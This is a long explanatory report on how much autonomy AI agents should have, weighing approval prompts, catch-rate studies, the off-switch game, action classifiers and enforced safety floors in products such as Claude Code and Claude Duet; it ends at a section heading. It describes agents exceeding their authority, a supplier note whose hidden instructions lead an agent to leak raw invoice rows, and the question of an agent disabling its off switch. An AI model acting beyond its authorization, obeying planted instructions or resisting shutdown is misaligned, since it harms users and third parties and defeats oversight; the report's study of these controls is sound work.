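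5. Assistants should therefore act without asking in most cases, wherever the user wants them to.

Nirghin and Nirghin, in *AI that acts before you ask is the next leap in intelligence*, argue most strongly for unattended work. They say today's systems achieve nothing until somebody notices a problem, remembers the AI and describes the problem well, so the user's own mind limits how useful the systems can be. Schachter, writing as a user in *Earned Autonomy*, says that if agents always draft and he always approves, the worst result is a bad draft, but the more he has to approve, the less relief he gets.

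People want such assistants. Hindustan Times cites more than 10 million downloads of the Muse app in little over a month. But Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, so its popularity is no evidence that people want assistants that don't ask. An assistant can also work unattended and still wait for approval before it acts. The joinery's assistant could match all the invoices overnight and present them as one batch for approval at eight in the morning, which would keep most of the saving. The delay would be a problem only for actions that can't wait until morning.

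*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats interruption more exactly, by modelling several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent lacks a fact, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, and can ask the person, search old records or work on other parts of the job. The model assigns separate penalties to delay, searching, interrupting the person and answering.

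Searching becomes less promising with every failure. If *s* is the chance that the records hold the answer, and *f* the chance that one search finds it when they do, the next search after *k* failures succeeds with probability

s × f × (1 − f)^k ÷ (1 − s + s × (1 − f)^k)

With s = 0.6 and f = 0.5, that is 30 percent for the first search, 21 percent for the second and 14 percent for the third. At some point, asking the person becomes better than searching again. Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while it works. They find that the best question for the person to answer next depends on all the questions waiting. In 864 synthetic cases, their method of coordinating agents had an average cost 18 to 31 percent lower than three common rules for when to ask.

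So interruptions have a downside, but better timing can reduce it without giving the agent more freedom. The model covers only missing facts, not missing permission, and assumes that every answer is correct. An agent can find the timber's delivery address in an old order, but that order doesn't authorize it to make a payment.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of the company's own products, argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest 0.1 percent of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were giving existing models more autonomy. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks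 doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Its researchers acknowledge that duration is a poor measure of autonomy, that the longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and that Claude judged whether the staff's sessions had succeeded. Programming is also unusually easy to check, since one can run the code. A long stretch of work shows what users allowed, and an agent can finish a task well but do something unauthorized along the way.

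Independent tests give reason to worry that models will act without the approval they need. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) cites a benchmark built from 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority, in which four models acted without authorization in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs. Those tasks make the mistake more likely, so the rate in everyday use is presumably lower. In Pochampally's own tests, ten models first judged whether a proposed action needed the user's approval, then carried out the same kind of task with tools. All ten stopped to ask less often when they acted, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. Anthropic may be right that models can finish longer jobs than people give them, but recognizing which actions need permission is a separate ability, and the evidence for it is weaker.

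The user's right to decide is a strong argument when the risk is her own, but a weaker one when others share the risk and may have a say too. HotNews.ro's *Noua promisiune a industriei AI riscă să aducă și mai mult haos* reports that Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have begun to restrict agents' access to customers' accounts, in some cases after customers handed over their logins. Some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, and a bank can't easily tell a customer's order from an agent's misunderstanding.

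It can also be unclear what the user decided. Pochampally asked three computer science students to label the same scenarios. When an agent was about to do something the user hadn't requested, about 53 percent of their votes were for letting it go ahead. If people split almost evenly over an instruction, a rule that the agent must follow the user's wishes would not protect them all equally. The right to decide is strongest where the user has made a specific choice, such as a named supplier and a maximum sum, and it applies equally to a user who wants her assistant to ask about everything. Whether a platform should keep some limits against the user's wishes depends partly on how much they reduce the assistant's usefulness.

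### Autonomy earned one task at a time

A middle view is that no single level of autonomy is right for an assistant as a whole. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) asks what level each task deserves and what verification makes that level defensible. On this view, an agent should start with little freedom and gain more where it has done well, because reliability and possible harm differ from task to task, a good record on a task is evidence about that task, and permissions can be taken back. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a system in which agents gain permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when their performance drops. AWS sells a platform for running agents, so it has an interest in customers trusting them with more.

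Users already seem to judge permissions case by case. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which used interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners decide what to permit based on scope, risk, the task and its environment. They also consider whether they can undo the action and work out afterward what happened.

When mistakes are rare, though, a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the joinery's assistant makes 300 payments without an error. If each payment carries the same independent risk, the owner can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. At 20 invoices a month, those payments take 15 months. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, she would need about 3,000 error-free payments, which would take more than twelve years.

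The record also describes past conditions, so a new model, a new supplier or rewritten instructions make part of it obsolete. A fraudster can wait until the assistant has earned its permission, and handling 300 honest invoices correctly is little evidence that it would catch a forged one. Revoking the permission afterwards protects only later payments. Earned autonomy works best for tasks that are frequent, easy to check and easy to undo, because the owner gets evidence quickly and mistakes do little harm. For rare and irreversible actions, she may never collect enough evidence, so she should keep approving them herself.

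### When a question is worth its cost

A simple model puts these arguments on one scale. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, *h* the share of harmful actions that the user catches when asked, and *c* the cost of asking. An agent that acts without asking causes an average loss of p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time, and the harmful actions that she misses still cost p × (1 − h) × L. Asking is cheaper when

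c + p × (1 − h) × L < p × L, which simplifies to p × h × L > c

Suppose an AI assistant orders supplies for an office. One order in a hundred is harmful (p = 0.01), a harmful order costs $500 (L), and asking the user about an order costs 50 cents of their time. If the user catches nine in ten harmful orders (h = 0.9), asking saves an average of p × h × L = 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50 per order, a net gain of $4.00. Asking would still save money if the user caught only slightly more than one harmful order in ten. The 0.9 is an assumption, and only experiments can show how many harmful actions people catch.

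The answer changes quickly with the task. The figures below are illustrative, with h = 0.9 and c = $0.50 throughout.

| Action | p | L | p × h × L | Does asking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order supplies | 0.01 | $500 | $4.50 | Yes |
| Add a calendar entry | 0.01 | $5 | $0.045 | No |
| Repeat a regular order | 0.001 | $500 | $0.45 | No, by 5 cents |
| Pay a new account | 0.001 | $20,000 | $18.00 | Yes |

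On these numbers, the middle position does better than either extreme. An assistant that asked about everything would waste the user's time with questions about the calendar, and one that never asked would skip the question about the new account, even though asking it is worth $18 and costs only 50 cents.

The formula holds only if the user approves every harmless action, and real users sometimes refuse them. If a user refuses a share *r* of harmless actions, each worth *B* to her, asking is worthwhile only when p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × r × B. If the office manager refuses 5 percent of harmless orders and each is worth $20, the right-hand side rises to $1.49 and asking is still worthwhile. If each is worth $100, it rises to $5.45 and asking loses money.

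L also depends on whose losses are counted. For the regular order, if L includes only the user's own $500 loss, asking costs slightly more than it is worth. If each bad order also costs a supplier $200, L is $700, the question is worth 63 cents, and the assistant should ask. Including the supplier's loss reflects Gabriel and Manzini's concern for non-users. A user who decides only for herself would leave that loss out.

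Some decisions shouldn't go through the formula. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework that weighs silence, asking, assisting and acting by their benefits and costs, first rules out any outside action if the agent's authorization is unknown, though the agent may still ask for authorization. A good expected value doesn't give the agent permission to act. The formula also depends on an estimate of p. The joinery's assistant would have estimated a very low risk for the false account number from March, because nothing in its notes looked wrong. The owner's rule about changed account numbers doesn't require an estimate.

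### Deferring to a user who knows better

In the asking formula, the user catches mistakes, but she may also know better than the agent what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent has reason to let a person stop it, if it aims to benefit her but is unsure what would.

Suppose the joinery's assistant finds a one-day offer on a batch of oak. If the owner still plans to build the staircase in oak, buying the batch is worth +10 to her. If she has switched to ash, it is worth −30. She knows which wood she will use, but the assistant can only assign a probability of 0.8 to oak and 0.2 to ash. It has three choices.

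- It can buy at once, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 on average.
- It can drop the idea, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the purchase and wait. A rational owner allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Without her, the best the assistant can do is 2, so deferring to her adds 6. If U is the value of the action to the user and E an average over the assistant's uncertainty, the gain is

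E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For an assistant that aims to benefit its user, letting a rational user decide whether it acts is, on average, at least as good as acting without asking or switching itself off. Suppose the action is worth U to the user and switching off is worth 0. She picks the better option, so the result is max(U, 0), which is never less than U or 0. Deferring to her is strictly better on average if the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The assistant therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, since a rational user presses it only when that is better for her.

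The result depends on the user being right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of human error by giving the person some probability of making the wrong choice. If the joinery's owner decides correctly with probability *q*, for good and bad purchases alike, waiting is worth 8q − 6(1 − q), or 14q − 6.

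| Chance that the owner decides correctly | Value of waiting | Gain over buying at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 57% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Here deferring helps if she is right slightly more than half the time. But the more confident the assistant is, the more accurate she has to be. If it puts the chance that she wants the oak at 0.99, buying at once is worth 9.6, and deferring helps only if she is right more than 97 percent of the time. The core of the formal case for wide independence is that a well-informed agent gains little from a fallible supervisor. The danger is that the 0.99 is the assistant's own estimate, so an assistant that is confident and wrong will skip the question that would have corrected it.

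Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for an agent whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π is the probability that the user approves an action, and π′ measures how strongly that probability rises with the action's value. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the agent's best guess. If she approves everything without looking, π′ and Pr(C) are both zero for an action the agent expects to be good, and her approval adds nothing. If she refuses at random, π′ is zero and deferring to her does harm. Designers can't solve this by making agents as unsure as possible, because an agent that is less confident than its evidence warrants becomes ineffective.

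Apart from the cost of asking, c, the asking formula is a special case of the off-switch game, which assumes that waiting costs nothing. If the owner approves every good purchase and catches a share h of the bad ones, deferring to the owner gains p × h × L, or 0.2 × h × 30 in this example. With h = 0.9, the gain is 5.4, and subtracting a cost of 1 per question leaves 4.4.

The original game also assumes that the owner knows the full value of the purchase, and this simplification matters more at the joinery. She may see only a supplier's name and a price on her phone, while the assistant has read the whole correspondence. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side sees only part of the situation, an agent can have new reasons to act without waiting, even if it wants only what the user wants. An approval prompt that shows her the relevant emails therefore helps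 her decide and gives the assistant a better reason to wait for her answer. None of this covers an agent that a fraudster's message has hijacked, because the game assumes that the agent is working for her.

### Six thousand actions a month

An error rate that looks negligible for one action may matter for an assistant that runs continuously. Suppose the office's assistant takes 6,000 actions a month, about 200 a day, and one in a thousand goes wrong. It would make an average of 0.001 × 6,000 = 6 errors a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of a month without any is 0.999^6,000, or about one in 400.

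At $500 each, six errors cost $3,000 a month. Asking about every action would also cost $3,000, at 50 cents a question, and would prevent $2,700 of the damage if the user still caught 90 percent of the errors. The office would be $300 worse off than with no questions. If each question takes half a minute, the questions would also take 50 hours a month, and probably no one would stay that attentive through 200 prompts a day.

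Asking only before irreversible actions is far better value. Anthropic found that only 0.8 percent of a sample of almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. At that rate, the assistant would ask about 48 of the office's 6,000 actions, which would cost $24 a month. If an irreversible mistake costs $5,000, each question prevents $4.50 of expected loss. Anthropic's sample comes from one company's customers, nearly half of it is software engineering, and Claude classified the calls, so the share may well be larger for an assistant that sends mail and pays bills all day. Even if it were ten times larger, the questions would cost $240 a month.

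Anthropic argues on similar grounds against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because it expects them to add friction without necessarily adding safety. The arithmetic supports this objection, but it doesn't justify leaving the other 5,952 actions unreviewed, because nearly all of the six monthly errors will be among them. Somebody has to find and undo those errors afterward, which takes a readable log and time to read it.

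An always-on assistant's errors are also often not independent. The expected number is still six, but the errors cluster in some months. A single false note, like the one from March, can cause a run of errors after several clean months, when the user has probably stopped checking.

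## How well human approval works

The rule for when an assistant should ask assumed that its user catches nine in ten harmful actions. Psychologists had reason to doubt such a figure decades before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the jobs left to people after engineers automate a factory or a cockpit. Engineers automate what they know how to automate, which leaves the operator mostly to watch for faults and take over when one occurs.

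People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Plants therefore use alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken, and operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. The most awkward problem is that operators can't check each decision as it happens, because the company installed the computer to decide faster and better than they do. At best, they can judge whether the result looks acceptable.

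An approval prompt solves part of this because the harness stops at the right moment, so the user doesn't have to spot it. But a person can click "approve" without reading, just as they can fill in the log without reading. The joinery's owner may have approved 300 correct invoices by the time the forged one arrives. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to agents and adds that oversight wears down the abilities it depends on. An owner who only approves invoices may gradually lose her sense of what oak should cost.

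### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code is the best-documented case, because until August 2026 it asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found in its February 2026 usage study that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched off all approvals in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it around ten times.

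Anthropic interprets the two trends to mean that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A footnote to the study gives other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them, and some of the rise in automatic approval may just be people changing a default that didn't suit them.

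The causes of the interruptions support the more ordinary explanations. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the largest groups were users supplying missing context or corrections (32 percent) and users stopping an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Anthropic's list of five causes doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. A user can also only interrupt an agent while watching it, which the joinery's owner can't do at three in the morning.

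Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users accept 97 percent of approval prompts. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because if one action in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99 percent. By comparison, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they evidently read plans and have opinions about them.

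This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. When an agent presents a plan, the user reviews decisions she was already making, whereas most prompts concern details she had left to the agent. Still, many rejected plans were probably harmless, and the user just wanted the work done differently, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans.

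People stop looking closely at what they approve, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. Many also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A common kind of rule allows any Python program to run, which permits almost anything because the agent can write the program. Annoyance with individual prompts thus leads people to grant broad permissions that stay in force after the annoyance has passed.

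*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let actions run automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed choice.

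### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Researchers have to plant dangerous actions to find out whether people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study that the testers knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

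The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic also gave the commands to its *action classifier*, called auto mode, which is a separate model that allows or blocks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
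|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who click faster. But fatigue within the session can't explain why testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands near the start, so shorter sessions alone would still have left most of them approved. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, and some may not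 have cared what happened to a test machine.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6 percent as a general fact about people. Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the post that announced the classifier as the default. The testers had no stake in the code, and someone whose own customer records were at risk would presumably look harder. The classifier faced commands chosen because they were clearly dangerous. Anthropic had measured a higher miss rate on a small set of real overreaching actions in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it also conceded that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The experiment compares the classifier with the average person clicking through prompts, which is a lower standard. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026)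 accepts that constantly asking users to confirm actions doesn't produce safe behavior, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real use, where people had something to lose. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

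The result agrees with the experiment, but flagged sessions are not a random sample. Take an invented example in which 6 in every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in both modes. If the safety system flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 10,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, then 6.0 percent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 percent of the flagged automatic ones are harmful, even though neither mode is safer. Ruling out this effect would require knowing how often the system flags sessions in each mode. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so users chose their mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

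### Independent experiments

The independent studies test whether people stop bad actions when asked to approve them, and people did considerably better than in Anthropic's study. However, none of these studies repeats Anthropic's design, which hid one dangerous prompt among dozens of harmless ones.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who reviewed every action stopped 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached. Only 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was traveling, but 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user can reasonably welcome a call they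 didn't ask for.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied harm that a single approval prompt may not reveal. In their example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. In the study, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, and those shown a conventional approval prompt stopped 45 percent of the unsafe requests.

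The largest data set comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports more than 40,000 runs, and its author warns that the game is not an academic study.

| Test | Who decided | Harmful or unauthorized share | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
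| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | About 66% |

The results probably differ largely because of how rare the danger was. When a third or more of the requests are bad, people soon learn to look for them. The game supports this explanation, since its players missed only 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases a whole disk, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86 percent of commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. The commands, the people and the stakes all differed, but many people seem able to recognize a dangerous command if they are looking for one. People seldom look for one in everyday use, so Anthropic's design is more realistic in this respect.

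In the game, too, vigilance led players to refuse actions they should have allowed. They blocked a routine command that clears out old build files 45 percent of the time. The fuller version of the asking formula counts such refusals against asking.

### Better prompts and fewer prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps, using four versions of the approval prompt with 20 people each. People stopped 45.0 percent of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description, and 56.7 percent when it showed the exact details of the action. That rose to 67.5 percent when they also saw the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. The fourth version organized the same facts around the action's consequence, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, and people stopped 75.8 percent. The difference between the last two versions could be chance,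 but the overall rise is large. The median decision time also rose, from 16 seconds to 33, and people approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests.

Showing people fewer prompts had less encouraging results. In one of Yan's groups, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. People still approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every action. A third group wrote its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Most of the rules required the assistant to ask first, and when it did, participants approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions, perhaps because having written the rules made them feel protected. Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random, so its results can't be cleanly compared with the others. Participants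 in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control reveals little about how much overreach she catches.

### The formula with measured catch rates

Asking the user is worthwhile when p × h × L, the average loss that the user's check prevents, exceeds the cost of asking. The table keeps the earlier figures for the cost of asking ($0.50), ordering office supplies (p = 0.01, L = $500) and paying a new account (p = 0.001, L = $20,000), but replaces the assumed catch rate, h, with measured rates.

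| Share caught | Where the rate comes from | Gain from asking: supplies | Gain from asking: new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Earlier assumption | $4.50 | $18.00 |
| 59.6% | Yan | $2.98 | $11.92 |
| 45% | Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | $2.25 | $9.00 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic, all testers | $0.68 | $2.72 |
| 5% | Anthropic, after 50 prompts | $0.25 | $1.00 |

For supplies, asking breaks even at a catch rate of 10 percent. It gains a net 18 cents per order at 13.6 percent and loses 25 cents at 5 percent. That loss may be slightly too high, because someone who clicks without reading spends less than 50 cents' worth of time. It is uncertain which catch rate applies to a real office. Harmful orders are rare there, as in Anthropic's experiment, but the user is spending her own money, which should make her more careful than a paid tester.

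Lower catch rates make the case for asking about everything much weaker. For the office assistant with 6,000 actions a month, asking about every action costs $3,000. The questions prevent $2,700 of damage at a catch rate of 90 percent, but only $408 at 13.6 percent and $150 at 5 percent. The user would also get 200 prompts a day and pass the fiftieth before lunch.

Asking the user before paying a new account is worthwhile in every row of the table. But at the bottom, where the user catches 5 percent of bad payments, asking prevents only $1 of the $20 expected loss per payment.

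### Which approvals to keep

Few approval prompts are worth keeping. The strongest candidates are prompts for irreversible steps with a large possible loss, such as a payment to a new account, an email to every customer or the deletion of records that have no backup. With only a handful of prompts, each could take half a minute and include the information shown in Hossain and colleagues' better versions. For the timber payment, the prompt would show the owner's original instruction, the exact account and amount, and that the account number came from an unfamiliar address in March. Anthropic, which now lets its classifier decide most cases, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

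Plans are the other good candidate for human approval. Every Monday, the joinery's assistant could present the week's payments as one plan, listing each supplier, the total and any changes. The owner has opinions about such a plan, but not about 40 separate calls to the bank's software. The evidence for approving plans is less direct, because none of these experiments hid a dangerous step in a plan. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user approves it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The approval protects the owner only if the harness compares each payment with the plan and stops any that differ.

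For the many small actions that a user can undo, records and an undo function are more worthwhile than approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, also recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones, and providing checkpoints so that people can reverse mistakes. But only 20 percent of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

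Checking the work afterward isn't always enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily found defects that made a check fail, but when defective code passed the available checks, they often missed the problem and remained highly confident. Bainbridge recommended in 1983 that automatic systems fail obviously. At the joinery, this would mean a morning report that puts a changed account number or an unusually high price at the top, rather than on line 160 of a list of completed actions.

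## What a safety floor is and how it is enforced

A *safety floor* is a limit that software outside the model enforces and that neither the user nor the agent can lower. This makes it firmer than an approval prompt that the user controls. The joinery's owner has good reason to keep an approval prompt for payments to new accounts, but she could get tired of it one evening and switch it off. Many users of Claude Code did something similar when they wrote rules that let almost any command run.

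A safety floor stops a forbidden command even after the model has produced it, so a limit that exists only in the model's training or instructions isn't a floor. A floor also applies even when the user wants an exception, unlike a *default*, which applies until the user or an administrator changes it.

| Limit | Does it stop a forbidden command that the model has produced? | Can the user remove it? |
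|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | Yes | No |
| Default enforced by software | Yes, while it is switched on | Yes |
| Rule trained into the model | No | No, though a clever request may get around it |
| Instruction that the user wrote | No | Yes |

The owner can always ask for more protection than the floor gives her. She can't change the floor itself, but the platform can. If a separate model enforces the floor, it will sometimes let a forbidden action through even though nobody has lowered the limit.

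### Prohibitions, mandatory approval and withheld access

A platform can build a floor in three ways. A *prohibition* blocks an action whatever the user says. *Mandatory approval* allows an action only if the user has approved that particular instance. *Withheld access* keeps from the agent something it would need to act, such as a password.

Claude Duet has limits of all three kinds. The table is based on Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from The Indian Express.

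| Action | Duet's rule | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trade securities, move money between bank accounts, or use someone else's account | Never, even with approval | Prohibition |
| Share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government ID numbers | Never, even when asked | Prohibition |
| Make a payment or create an account | Only with approval each time | Mandatory approval |
| Delete information or send a potentially sensitive message | Only with approval | Mandatory approval |
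| Share health or financial details | Only with explicit consent, which an instruction to send them can supply | Mandatory approval, possibly given in advance |
| Read the user's passwords, browser cookies or sign-in tokens | Not possible | Withheld access |
| Anything else | An action classifier decides | Automated check |

The rule on payments also applies to routines that run in the background, so the owner couldn't give Duet the standing permission she gave her assistant in January. The bad payment in April would have needed a click from her, though she might well have clicked.

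Products are easiest to compare on purchases. Muse and Dots also check with the user before each one, according to their makers. Messages are harder to compare, because even the descriptions of Duet vary. Anthropic said at launch that Duet was designed to ask before it sends a message, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026). Five days later, Help Net Security listed only "potentially sensitive messages" among the actions that need approval. Under the later description, Duet might send a routine reply, such as one confirming a delivery date, without asking.

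Mandatory approval works as a floor only if the model can't supply the approval itself. Duet's approval card, which shows the proposed action, its destination and its content, is separate from the model. A fraudster's email claiming that the owner has already agreed might therefore influence which payment Duet proposes, but the owner would still have to approve that payment on the card.

Duet's app keeps passwords from the agent by collecting them in its own form, encrypting them and sending them straight to the cloud browser, which enters them on the website. For connected apps, a separate service outside the agent's workspace adds the sign-in token to each request. An attacker who takes control of the agent then has no password to steal. The owner could still be tricked into typing her password into a fake version of the form, and Anthropic warns users about this.

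Hiding a password from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is signed in. *1Password Now Has A Tool For Logging Agents Into Your Accounts* describes a similar service for Muse, Dots and other agents, in which the user approves a request and the password manager fills in the sign-in form. The agent never learns the password, but it can then do whatever the account allows. If the owner wants an assistant that can read her bank statements but not spend her money, she needs to give it a bank login that can't make payments.

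### Limits that only look fixed

Duet's ban on trading securities clearly meets half of the definition, because the user's approval doesn't lift it. It's less certain whether the ban meets the other half, because Help Net Security doesn't report how Anthropic enforces it. *Claude Code can now take over your computer to complete tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a similar limit in another product by training Claude to avoid moving or investing money when it operates a person's computer. Anthropic warned that such safeguards "aren't absolute".

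If Duet's ban worked only this way, it would be a trained rule that can't be turned off, and it would occasionally fail. Anthropic also runs a separate check on each of Duet's actions outside the model, so the ban probably has some outside enforcement. But Duet often works through a browser, where a stock trade is a click on a web page. Software can refuse a command called "trade" every time, but recognizing a trade from clicks takes interpretation, which can be wrong.

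The wording of a prohibition can also leave its scope unclear. Duet may never move money between bank accounts, which would rule out paying the joinery's timber supplier by bank transfer, but it may make payments with approval. The Indian Express reports that Duet's purchases go through the digital wallets Link or Shop Pay, so Anthropic may want to exclude bank transfers altogether. Or it may mean to prohibit only transfers between a user's own accounts. If all bank transfers are prohibited, Duet couldn't pay most of the joinery's invoices.

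Claude Code has rules Anthropic calls *hard denies*. They cover actions such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service, and the action classifier is designed never to approve them, even if the user asks. But the rules apply only in auto mode, and Anthropic says that a user who wants to go ahead can leave that mode or run the command herself. By the definition above, a hard deny is therefore a default, despite its name. That may be reasonable on a programmer's own computer, where she could type the same command without any agent.

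A company can set a real floor for its employees if it chooses the right setting. Claude Code lets an organization add *soft denies*, which are further actions for the classifier to block. Anthropic warns that a single developer's exception can override them, so they are "not a hard policy boundary". A deny rule in the organization's managed settings blocks the action before it reaches the classifier, and the developer can't override it. According to Anthropic, deny rules hold even in the mode that skips permission checks. Administrators can edit the rule, so for them it is a default rather than a floor.

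A name can also make a limit sound stronger than it is. Claude Code's "working directory boundary" is a prompt that, in manual mode, asks the user for approval before file tools read or write outside the folder where Claude Code started. According to Anthropic, once the user approves a shell command, that command can write anywhere her user account can. To confine it, she has to turn on the *sandbox*, a restriction that the operating system enforces.

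Anthropic's browser extension has both types of limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users can choose whether Claude asks before every action, screens its own actions, or skips approvals, so how often it asks is a default. The block on some websites, including sites with adult or pirated content, is a floor. It covers only the sites on a list, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the company has probably not found every site in these categories and asks users to report omissions.

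Parties other than the platform can also set a floor. Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site shortly after Muse launched, citing privacy and security risks, and neither Meta nor Muse's users can lift that block.

### How auto mode checks an action

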